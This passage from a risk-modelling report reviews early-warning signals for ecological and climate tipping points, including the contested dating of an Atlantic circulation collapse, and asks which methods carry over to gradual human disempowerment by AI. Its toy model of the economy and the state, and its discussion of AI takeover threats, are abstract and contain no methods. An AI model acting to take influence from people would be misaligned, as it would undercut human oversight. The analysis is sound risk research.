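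Williams and colleagues had no direct record of which species depended on which, so they inferred the links from 24 samples. If two species tended to be plentiful in the same places, the model treated the loss of one as a threat to the other. They kept only the strongest correlations, but even a strong correlation may arise because both species thrive in cold water. It is similarly hard to tell from ΔCoVaR whether distress is spreading between banks or has a common cause. They also limited the model to secondary extinctions to prevent an uncontrollable cascade, so its results can't show how far a real cascade would go.

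## Early-warning signals before ecological and climate shifts

Food-web models require information about which species depend on which, and ecologists seldom have it. Early-warning signals require much less. Researchers repeatedly measure one property of a system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and look for signs in its fluctuations that a tipping point is near. The signals appeared before the shift in a well-known lake experiment, but they have performed poorly on ordinary field records. In 2023, two researchers used them to estimate a date for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation.

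### Slower recovery near a threshold

A healthy lake returns to normal fairly quickly after a storm. As a system approaches some kinds of tipping point, the forces that pull it back to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

The simplest model tracks x, the system's distance from its normal state:

dx = −λx·dt + σ·dW

Here λ is the recovery rate, dW represents random shocks and σ sets their size. Without new shocks, x shrinks to exp(−λΔt) times its starting value over a period Δt. Because new shocks are unrelated to old ones, this factor is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation. As λ falls towards zero, the autocorrelation rises towards 1.

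The variance V measures how widely x swings. Over a short time dt, recovery reduces the variance by 2λV·dt, while new shocks add σ²·dt. These balance when V = σ²/(2λ), so the variance grows as λ falls.

| | λ = 1 per year | λ = 0.1 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover from half of a shock | 0.7 years | 6.9 years |
| Autocorrelation of yearly measurements | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Variance | 0.5σ² | 5σ² |

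An observer can look for both signals without knowing where the threshold is, but most of the change comes late. In the standard model of a tipping point, λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Halfway to the threshold, λ is still 71% of its original value and the variance has risen by only 41%. λ falls to a tenth of its original value only after the system has covered 99% of the distance.

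Slow recovery also makes the signals harder to measure, because successive measurements become more alike and each adds less information. With 50 years of data, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 20% of the variance if the recovery rate λ is 1 per year, and 63% if λ is 0.1. Fang and colleagues note that many climate records are too short for these methods or have gaps.

Both signals can have other causes. Stormier weather increases the variance by making the shocks larger, and longer-lasting weather patterns increase the autocorrelation.

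### The Peter Lake experiment

Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals by pushing a whole lake over a threshold. Small fish dominated Peter Lake, in Michigan, and ate the tiny animals that graze on algae. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. They expected the bass to take control of the food web. They also monitored neighbouring Paul Lake, where they added no fish.

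Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the shift was complete. Paul Lake had the same weather, which helped rule out a hot summer or a run of storms as the cause. The result is good evidence that critical slowing down can happen in a real ecosystem and that people can detect it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the signals give useful notice. They appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so the lead time is shorter if measured to the start of the shift rather than its end. The researchers also knew which shift to expect and could choose what to measure. Few lakes are monitored this closely, and one lake can't show how often the signals fail.

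### Missed warnings and false alarms

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe and colleagues (2016) estimated how often the signals fail, using 126 long-term records of 55 kinds of organisms in seas and fresh water. They looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed significantly, and checked whether a rise in variance or autocorrelation had accompanied each one.

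| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Turning point, no warning | 38% | 40% |
| Warning, no turning point | 53% | 47% |

By these figures, rising variance warned of only about one turning point in five, and about one variance warning in seven was correct. Autocorrelation did slightly better. The table leaves out periods with neither a warning nor a turning point, so it doesn't show how often a stable population would set off a false alarm.

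A defender of the theory could reply that many turning points are not tipping points, so critical slowing down would not precede them. A fish population, for example, may grow and then shrink simply because its food supply did. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) classified the abrupt changes in plankton records from lakes around the world and found few that fitted the theory of critical transitions. Most of the indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning model also did poorly.

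The theory may therefore be right about a type of shift that is uncommon in lakes. But a lake manager doesn't know in advance which type is coming, and so can't tell whether the theory will apply. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes a large analysis of field data in which threshold-like responses were rarely detectable, and notes that most research on ecological tipping points still relies on models.

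### Choosing only the systems that collapsed

Much of the evidence for early-warning signals comes from systems chosen because they had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* that this selection makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated systems in which conditions never worsened, so no threshold was approaching, but some of the systems collapsed by chance. Among those that collapsed, the usual statistics gave too many false warnings. A system that collapses by chance has usually just had a run of shocks in the same direction, and that run can look like slow recovery.

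The fallacy is to confuse the chance of a warning before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after a warning. Suppose 10 lakes in 1,000 are approaching a threshold, and a signal detects 8 of them but also goes off in 10% of the healthy lakes. Researchers who studied only the 10 lakes after they collapsed would find an 80% success rate. A manager monitoring all 1,000 would get 107 warnings, 99 of them false.

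Studies of ancient climate shifts have the same problem. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of the Earth's greenhouse climate about 34 million years ago, made from sediment that formed before the shift. This was one of eight studies of past shifts, and researchers already knew that all of those shifts had happened. A fairer test would also include long periods when the climate stayed stable. The Peter Lake study avoids the problem because Carpenter and colleagues chose the lake before it had shifted.

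### Shifts that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs when gradually worsening conditions slow a system's recovery from disturbances. A large enough shock can push a system into another state without any change in its recovery rate, and Fang and colleagues explain that the usual warning signals are unreliable in such cases. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra simulated random collapses of this kind in the Atlantic circulation.

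The signals can also fail when conditions change too fast for a system to keep up. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) found that the Atlantic circulation in a climate model remained stable up to 5.5 °C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, much more slowly than it does now. With faster increases, it collapsed at about 2 °C. The tipping network of Wunderling and colleagues can't represent this effect of speed because it gives each element a single critical temperature.

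Before North Africa dried out at the end of its humid periods, the climate "flickered" between wet and dry. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports extreme events lasting 20–80 years that began more than a thousand years before the main shift. A search for gradually slower recovery from disturbances might miss this kind of warning.

Even when a signal correctly warns of a change, that change may be gradual and reversible rather than a collapse. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a metal that becomes magnetic as it cools. Its fluctuations grow near the critical temperature, but the magnetisation then increases smoothly from zero.

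### A date for the Atlantic circulation

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) is the most prominent attempt to estimate the date of a shift from these signals. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used a proxy, the surface temperature of the sea south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020. The circulation carries heat there, so the area should be cooler than it otherwise would be if the circulation weakens. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature.

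They assumed that the circulation has a tipping point and has been approaching it at a steady pace since 1924. Because λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, λ² should fall in a straight line and reach zero at the tipping point. If λ² had halved by 1990, for instance, the line would reach zero in 2056.

The Ditlevsens estimated the date from the variance and autocorrelation in a moving 55-year window, which gave 2057. They also estimated it by fitting the whole model at once, choosing the values that made the observed temperatures most likely. To get a margin of error for this second method, they used the fitted model to generate 1,000 artificial records and estimated a date from each.

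Their calculations also show that such a warning is useful only briefly. With variance measured over a 50-year window, the rise is too small to detect until about 60 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years or so, a random shock could well cause a collapse before the system reaches the threshold.

The published range has changed twice.

| Version | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 or 2069, depending on the method | 2034–2128 |
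| Journal article, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected article, August 2025 | 2057 or 2065, depending on the method | 2037–2109 |

The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a later and wider range of collapse dates than the article that made the news. When the article came out, the University of Copenhagen (2023) announced that the circulation would collapse "with 95 percent certainty" between 2025 and 2095 if emissions continued at the same level. The headline of *Gulf stream could collapse for first time in 12,000 years* (The Irish Times, 2023) included "as early as 2025", although only about 2.5% of the simulated estimates would have been earlier than that. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) fixed a coding error that had shifted the second method's estimate by eight years, and the range no longer includes 2025.

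The choice of proxy matters more than the coding error. Earlier researchers had subtracted the global temperature change only once, whereas the Ditlevsens subtracted it twice. When the Ditlevsens tried subtracting it once, their estimate moved to 2123, with an interval of 2075–2288. They wrote that this did not change their conclusions, but 2123 is outside the interval they give as their main result.

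### Dating a collapse that can't happen

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tried the Ditlevsens' method on a simulated system with no tipping point. The system always returned to normal, but they gave it a downward trend and made its random shocks more persistent over time. The method produced a collapse date every time. A simpler method, which extrapolates only the autocorrelation, did so about three-quarters of the time.

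They then applied the Ditlevsens' method to other reconstructions of sea temperature. With the same proxy, the estimated date ranged from this century to after the year 3000, and with other proxies it could be later than 4700. The reconstructions differ because ships took few measurements in the 19th century and researchers fill the gaps in different ways. The method used in the Ditlevsens' chosen reconstruction smooths out early fluctuations, so the variance appears to grow as measurements become more plentiful, even if the sea has not changed.

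Ben-Yami and colleagues also doubt that the circulation will keep approaching a threshold at a steady pace. The Ditlevsens pointed out that the logarithm of carbon dioxide in the air, which determines its warming effect, has risen in nearly a straight line. But it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly.

In April 2026, Morr, Boers and colleagues tested the corrected version in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. They replaced the Ditlevsens' equation, which always has a tipping point, with a slightly more flexible one that allows either a tipping point or a smooth decline. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well, and its best fit had no tipping point. They then used it to generate 1,000 artificial records with no collapse, and the Ditlevsens' method mostly predicted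 a collapse around the middle of this century. This is the most damaging result, because it shows that the method can produce the published date even when no collapse is coming.

The interval was also too narrow, even if the Ditlevsens' equation is right. In one set of trials with a true date of 3924, the 95% intervals from the original code almost never contained that date. The method did much better when the true values were close to the Ditlevsens' estimates. But with a true date of 2174, about 15% of trials gave an interval at least as early as the published one.

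The interval was narrow in large part because the Ditlevsens had added a penalty to stabilise the fit. Without the penalty, the interval is 2042–2834. The lower end moves by five years and the upper end by more than seven centuries, so the temperature record does little to limit how late a collapse could be.

The Ditlevsens acknowledged in their article that the uncertainty would be larger if their model was wrong. They defended the model by showing that its square-root curve fits simulated shutdowns in a range of climate models, even far from the threshold. This reasonably supports the shape of the curve. But in those simulations, researchers kept adding fresh water until the circulation collapsed, so the fit can't show whether the real circulation is on such a curve or how far along it is. In the corrected article, the Ditlevsens still predict with "high confidence" that tipping could come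 as soon as mid-century. The tests by Morr and colleagues don't support that confidence, but they don't rule out a collapse by then either.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Ben-Yami and colleagues consider it much safer to detect critical slowing down than to predict when a system will collapse. Detection shows only that the system has become less stable, so it doesn't require assumptions about the future. When they allowed for errors in the temperature records, several proxies still showed a significant loss of stability, while the estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to never. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) presents the signals as evidence that the threshold is getting closer.

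Some of the evidence for critical slowing down has not held up. Morr and colleagues found errors in how the Ditlevsens had averaged temperatures across the map and treated areas covered by sea ice. After correction, the proxy no longer showed a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) also questions whether the circulation has weakened. The circulation could have become less stable without weakening, but the Ditlevsens' method relies on both changes.

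Some researchers now look for physical signs instead of statistical ones. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a detailed climate model and found that the statistical signals depended on which years were analysed. It proposes monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes from observations that the circulation is heading towards tipping. In another simulation, described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream shifted 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show the Gulf Stream already drifting north, but have not recorded such a jump. Both signs come from simulated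 collapses, so they too have not been tested on a real one.

Climate models also disagree about whether a collapse would be permanent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, simulated warming of up to 10 °C. The circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed but recovered promptly when the climate cooled. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) also questions whether simulated collapses are true shifts between two stable states or only temporary responses. In such cases, λ might never reach zero and there would be no tipping date to estimate.

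The models all project that the circulation will weaken by 2100. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in the latest generation of models, but was less confident in this finding than it had been in earlier assessments. The simulated circulation may also be too stable.

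Direct measurements should help, but slowly. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic* cites an estimate that the instruments installed in 2004 need 29–67 years of data to detect a decline, which means some time between 2033 and 2071. Detecting a loss of stability may take far longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

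## Which methods transfer to AI disempowerment and which do not

Researchers can apply a method from finance, climate science or ecology to AI disempowerment only if the inputs it needs exist. Often they do not, because the links are not measured in a single unit, the loss has no market price and there is no large group of similar cases. The table compares how well the methods worked in their own fields.

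| Case | What researchers measured | Source of the links | Check against events | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage losses | Defaults and losses on pools of loans | An assumed correlation between borrowers | The crash of 2007–08 | Mostly understated the risk, though Lehman's loss in a crash was about right |
| Bank contagion | Losses passed between banks, or capital missing in a crash | Balance sheets with gaps filled by assumption, or share prices | Panics before 1933, in 2008 and in 2023 | Mixed: missed the main channels in 2008, but exaggerated defaults by ignoring rescues |
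| Climate tipping | Share of simulations with a cascade | Survey of experts in 2005–06 | None | Unknown |
| Climate damage | Output lost at a given temperature | Curves fitted to other studies, or weather records | None near 3 °C | A data error inflated one estimate; critics think DICE is too low |
| Northern cod | Number of fish | An assumed link between catch rates and the stock | Later surveys and the collapse | Understated the risk in the 1980s, overstated it in 2025 |
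| Extinction | Chance that a population falls below a threshold | Usually none; food webs use inferred or invented links | Later records of 21 populations | Small on average, large in both directions for single populations |
| Early-warning signals | Variance and autocorrelation | None needed | A lake experiment and 126 field records | Both missed shifts and false alarms |

### Errors in both directions

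Past failures of risk models don't justify raising every estimate of AI risk, because the errors ran in both directions. Models understated the risk before the mortgage crash and the collapse of northern cod. But a currency error inflated the best-known estimate of climate damage, and a population of vultures survived past the extinction date predicted by a viability analysis. The method for dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation produces a date even for simulated systems that can't collapse.

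Well-known cases are also a poor guide to how often models understate or overstate risk. Investigators examine a model after it understates a risk and disaster follows, but few people examine one that overstated a risk, because usually nothing happened. Underestimates are therefore likely to be overrepresented among famous failures, much as studies of lakes that collapsed make warning signals look more reliable than they are.

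Even a reader who was sure whether to correct an estimate up or down would not know by how much. Defaults at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were four to five times what the regulator's model predicted, while Lehman's estimate of losses in a crash needed hardly any correction.

### What AI disempowerment offers each method

A balance-sheet network model can be used only when the links are known. Eisenberg and Noe could calculate what every bank would pay because each link was a debt in dollars. Some links between the economy and the state are also sums of money. Suppose taxes on wages supply half of a government's revenue and AI halves total wages. If nothing replaces the lost tax, revenue falls by a quarter. But the most important link is between that loss of revenue and the government's attention to its citizens, and no accounting rule shows how much that attention will fall.

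Regulators could get better data on a narrower kind of contagion, in which many firms rely on similar AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models this for financial markets. It proposes testing firms against AI errors that affect many of them at once, and tracking an "AI Monoculture Index". The index is the product of three estimated quantities, one of which is how similar the firms' models are. If each estimate is 20% too high, the index is 73% too high. Even a perfectly accurate index would only measure exposure to shared mistakes, and people could lose influence to AI systems that make none.

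The mortgage analysts' copula would be easy to apply. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews copulas, expert surveys and random simulation as tools for AI risk. A forecaster could give the economy, the state and culture each a 20% chance of failure, then link the three with a chosen correlation. But mortgage analysts at least had default records for individual borrowers. The forecaster would have to guess both the 20% and the correlation, so the calculation could show only how the answer depends on those guesses.

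Measures such as SRISK and CoVaR work only when market prices reflect the loss. Bank shares fell in 2008 because shareholders were losing money. Disempowerment could make shareholders richer for years, since companies become more valuable when income moves from wages to profits. SRISK falls when share values rise, so it could fall while workers' share of income was shrinking. Share prices might still help identify companies that depend on the same AI supplier, because their shares would probably fall together if it failed.

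Viability analysis did well across 21 populations, but humanity is a single case. Researchers could instead compare how much influence people keep in different countries and industries. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) suggests that such comparisons might reveal little about any one society. It fits equations with random shocks to historical data. Its simulations of the United States start from the country's position in 1992 and reach widely scattered combinations of democracy and inequality by 2022. For Latium, in central Italy, the average simulation from 700 BCE follows the real direction of change, but individual runs vary widely. All these societies also needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, so we can't learn from them what happens when that need disappears.

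Early-warning signals work only if a system approaches a threshold slowly and has a long record. Labour's share of income has a long record, but most of it predates modern AI. With ten years of data, the standard error of a variance estimate would be about 45% of the variance, even for a system that recovers from half of a shock within nine months. If AI spreads through the economy in a decade or two, the shift could be over before anyone detects a trend. Human influence might also decline smoothly, with no threshold to detect.

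### An integrated assessment model for AI

Damage functions need data near the range of the forecast. American workers receive about 60% of national income today, and economists can study what happens when that share moves by a few points. Two formulas could give similar results for such small changes and very different results if the share fell to 5%, just as the climate formulas do for 6 °C of warming.

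The research group Epoch AI has nevertheless built an integrated assessment model for AI, *GATE* (2025). It has a loop like the one in DICE, with AI in place of the climate. Investment pays for computing power and research, which make AI more capable. AI then takes over more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. This feedback is reinforcing, whereas the feedback from climate damage in DICE is weakly stabilising.

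In the model's early results, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, and economic growth could rise to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. With the default settings, the model immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI itself calls this unrealistic. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights that the default settings also produce world growth of 23% in 2027.

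In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts" that do not represent its views, and says the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Checking the numbers by trying every setting would be hard. The model has more than 40 parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and giving each one just a low and a high value would produce over a trillion combinations.

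Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase economic output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast a forecast that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with arguments that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. After ten years at 30%, an economy would be nearly 14 times its original size.

A more basic limitation is that nobody in GATE can lose a vote or a share of income to someone else. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the consumption of a typical household. Users can choose a setting in which displaced workers never find another job, but the household still consumes what the machines produce. GATE could supply the economic part of a disempowerment model, but a modeller would have to add a formula relating automation to lost influence, and there are no data on extreme automation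 to fit it to.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, argues that modelling has to start somewhere and that written equations give people "a starting point to argue about". This is a fair defence of GATE, whose builders warn against taking its figures literally.

### A toy model of the economy and the state

The equation from the climate tipping network is also easy to borrow. Wunderling and colleagues note that researchers have already used it in economics and political science. Let x measure how far the state has slipped out of human influence, from about −1 (people in control) to about +1 (tipped). Every number in this example is invented. Without the time scale, the equation is:

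dx/dt = −x³ + x + c + ½·d·(e + 1)

Here c is the direct pressure of AI on the state, e is the economy's position on the same scale, and d is the strength of the link from the economy to the state. The state tips if the total push on it (everything after −x³ + x) exceeds about 0.385.

Suppose c is 0.20, so direct pressure alone would leave the state well short of tipping. It would need a further push of 0.185. An economy that has just tipped settles at about 1.15 and adds ½ × 2.15 × d, or about 1.08d, to the pressure on the state, so the state tips if d exceeds about 0.17. People keep control of the state if d is 0.15 and lose it if d is 0.20, and no existing data could distinguish between those two values.

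If people defend the state harder as they lose influence over the economy, this public backlash subtracts ½·b·(e + 1) from the push. The state then tips only if d exceeds 0.17 + b. If b is 0.1, the critical coupling rises to 0.27, so the backlash keeps the state from tipping when d is 0.2 but not when d is 0.3. If protest instead leads the government to restrict civil liberties, as Duvenaud fears, b is negative. When b is −0.1, the critical coupling falls to 0.07.

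A modeller could turn this into a percentage by drawing d at random, with all values up to some maximum equally likely. The table shows the share of runs in which the state tips.

| Largest d allowed | No backlash | Backlash protects the state (b = 0.1) | Backlash backfires (b = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 0% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 73% | 93% |

The results range from 0% to 93%, although the direct pressure on the state is the same throughout.

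The timing of the backlash matters too. If d is 0.25, the total push is about 0.47, and a backlash that comes before the state tips has to remove only about 0.085 of that push to prevent tipping. After the state has tipped, the push must fall below −0.385 to bring the state back, so the backlash has to remove about 0.85, ten times as much.

The equation assumes this irreversibility without drawing on evidence about governments. For the Atlantic circulation, Wunderling and colleagues could cite simple ocean models from the 1960s, more detailed models and ancient climate records, all of which suggest that it can have more than one stable state. Nobody has comparable evidence for human influence over an economy or a state. The order of events is also a guess. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture tips first, because it shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state.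 A toy model based on that view would start the cascade with culture instead.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies related mathematics to AI systems. In its model, one parameter varies at random, and there is no damage until it crosses a threshold. Perrier argues that, under certain conditions, an extreme loss is then almost as likely as a crossing. The paper contains no data and does not specify the parameter, though Perrier suggests computing power or the strength of an attack. The main result also assumes that damage is enormous immediately after the crossing. In Perrier's example, damage instead grows with the distance past the threshold, so an extreme loss would be less likely than a crossing.

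*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* includes more numbers but depends just as much on an assumed link. It projects 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade, to 2075 under five scenarios, including runaway AI and world war. The simulated world recovers within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. But if catastrophes modestly amplify one another, three to five of them put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone. Whether the path leads to recovery or extinction depends on the assumed strength of this amplification.

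### No precedent, no agreed end point and people who react

Several of the seven methods draw on past failures. Climate scientists have no recorded tipping cascade to study, but they can check parts of their models against physics and ancient climates. There is no equally reliable theory of how a government behaves when it stops needing its citizens. Oil states are a partial guide, but when their citizens lose influence, other people gain it, so these cases can't serve as a backtest for a loss of influence by people in general.

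The end point is also disputed. Kasirzadeh takes no position on whether to express accumulative risk in numbers, but suggests that a critical threshold should draw on risk assessments, historical precedents, expert consensus and continuous monitoring. Precedents are lacking and experts disagree, so monitoring is currently the most practical of these.

Ecologists get around this problem by testing forecasts that a population will fall below a threshold above zero, instead of forecasts of extinction. A forecaster could similarly estimate the chance that labour's share of income will stay below 40% for ten years, or that a national government will let AI make most of its benefit decisions with no appeal to a human. Other people could check these forecasts, although neither event would prove that people had permanently lost influence. Forecasters would have to fix the thresholds in advance, because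 changing them can change the result, as it did when Canada revised its benchmarks for northern cod.

People respond to forecasts about them, unlike the cod in a stock assessment. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that influence house prices by predicting them, which changes the data for the next prediction. A forecast of disempowerment could provoke resistance, which would make the forecast too high. It could also persuade companies that they must automate before their rivals do, which would make it too low.

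One remedy is to state what response a forecast assumes, as Saeri and colleagues did by asking for probabilities with and without new countermeasures. Some models of AI development assume no response. Jedlička cites a model of runaway self-improvement that allows for "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

Kolt and colleagues draw a policy conclusion that does not depend on a forecast. They argue that in a system where failures spread, the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates, because acting late does less good. For example, closing borders works better before a disease has spread, although officials then know less about it. They recommend acting early and revising rules as information arrives. This is sensible for rules that are easy to undo, but an early mistake in a costly, permanent rule could do lasting harm.

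### Methods that still work with little data

Conditional estimates, which predict what would happen if a given event occurred, transfer best. Lehman's analysts made good estimates of the losses a housing crash would cause but badly misjudged how likely one was. An economist could use existing tax records to estimate how much revenue a government would lose if wages fell by a third. Other questions, such as whether that government would still hold fair elections, are harder to answer from data. Conditional estimates can also still be unreliable, as Standard & Poor's crash scenario showed.

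Analysts can also work backwards from a failure to what might cause it, which banks call reverse stress testing. Nagaraj and Lee recommend it when analysts can't list all the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider normal for AI agents. Analysts testing Silicon Valley Bank this way could have started from a run on deposits and found the combination of uninsured depositors and bond losses, without estimating how likely either was.

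Engineers in the nuclear industry draw such searches as fault trees, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains. The failure goes at the top, and branches below it show which events must happen together and which are enough alone. For example, suppose citizens lose the state for good if three things happen:

- The government can pay its way without taxing their income.
- It can keep order without their cooperation.
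- No election or court can reverse the change.

Engineers call a set like this a minimal cut set if removing any event from it would prevent the failure. A country that kept enough human police and soldiers would block this route, even if nobody knew how likely the route was. But there might be other routes, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that analysts can infer little about the total risk from blocking one until they have examined the others and any shared weaknesses. Their analysis follows failures through six kinds of safeguard, from technical alignment to recovery, and doesn't score any of them.

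Fault trees do not naturally represent feedback loops, so they are better for finding weak points than for studying how disempowerment might build up. For non-linear risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends another engineering technique, systems-theoretic process analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control one another. Neither technique can establish which pathways are real. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people often dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values to put in them.

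If a model has uncertain links, a table of results by coupling strength, like the one from Wunderling and colleagues, is more useful than an average. Readers can see how strong the links have to be before a cascade becomes likely, and debate whether the real links are that strong.

Several indicators are also better than one, as long as analysts investigate when the indicators disagree. The gap between the two cod indices was evidence that at least one was wrong, but the assessors often simply chose a value between them. For AI, labour's share of income might hold steady while officials lost the ability to overrule automated decisions. The chatbot study by Sharma and colleagues could show a third trend, because the researchers distinguish what they measured from a lasting loss of influence over institutions.

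Researchers could choose indicators using the four criteria for systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues draw from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably. Labour's share of income mainly measures scale. A count of officials who could run the tax system without AI would be better evidence about irreversibility. Hacker and colleagues also distinguish failures of a single widely used AI model from the risks of building AI into courts, police forces and other institutions. Gradual disempowerment is mostly the second type of risk, so tests of individual models would provide little evidence about it.

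### Whether to state a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such probabilities. They discuss extinction, but much of their argument also applies to permanent disempowerment. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics. For an AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable past cases and no theory that covers technological progress and politics.

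They don't think a forecaster's record solves the problem, because scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except for saying 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first one score better under a common scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, which is still far more than anyone makes.

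This objection is weaker for the published estimates of disempowerment, many of which are well above 1%. A forecaster who habitually said 50% when the true probability was 5% would soon score badly on ordinary questions. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting a society that no longer needs people.

Forecasters also disagree widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few changed their minds, although the tournament lasted months and the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts as research and as a help to private decision-makers, but object to a government using them to justify burdensome restrictions, because the government owes the people affected an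 explanation that the forecasters can't supply.

Stating a number is still useful because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 30% and another 2%, without noticing that they disagree. Changes in an estimate also show what a forecaster expected. Suppose labour's share of income fell by ten points in five years. A forecaster whose risk estimate rose from 1% to 10% would have been surprised, while one whose estimate rose from 50% to 52% had mostly expected it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that purely qualitative analyses make it difficult to decide which safeguards to pay for first.

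*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that quantifying AI risk lets people compare it with better-studied dangers and with the limits that regulators set. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can test an aircraft's parts and learn from millions of real flights. A probability of disempowerment would have no such evidence behind it, yet it would look equally solid beside the aviation figure. The paper demonstrates its method on AI-assisted cyberattacks, a much narrower risk than disempowerment.

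The dispute over the probability matters most for expensive restrictions. Suppose a government could keep enough trained officials to take work back from AI, at a cost of 0.1% of national output, and that it considers disempowerment as bad as losing half of output over the same period. The policy is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disempowerment by at least 0.2 percentage points, so people who put the risk at 5% and at 50% could both support it. A policy that cost 5% of output would have to lower the probability by 10 points. Someone who put the risk at 5% would reject it even if it eliminated the risk, while someone at 50% might accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is also hardest to meet for expensive restrictions.
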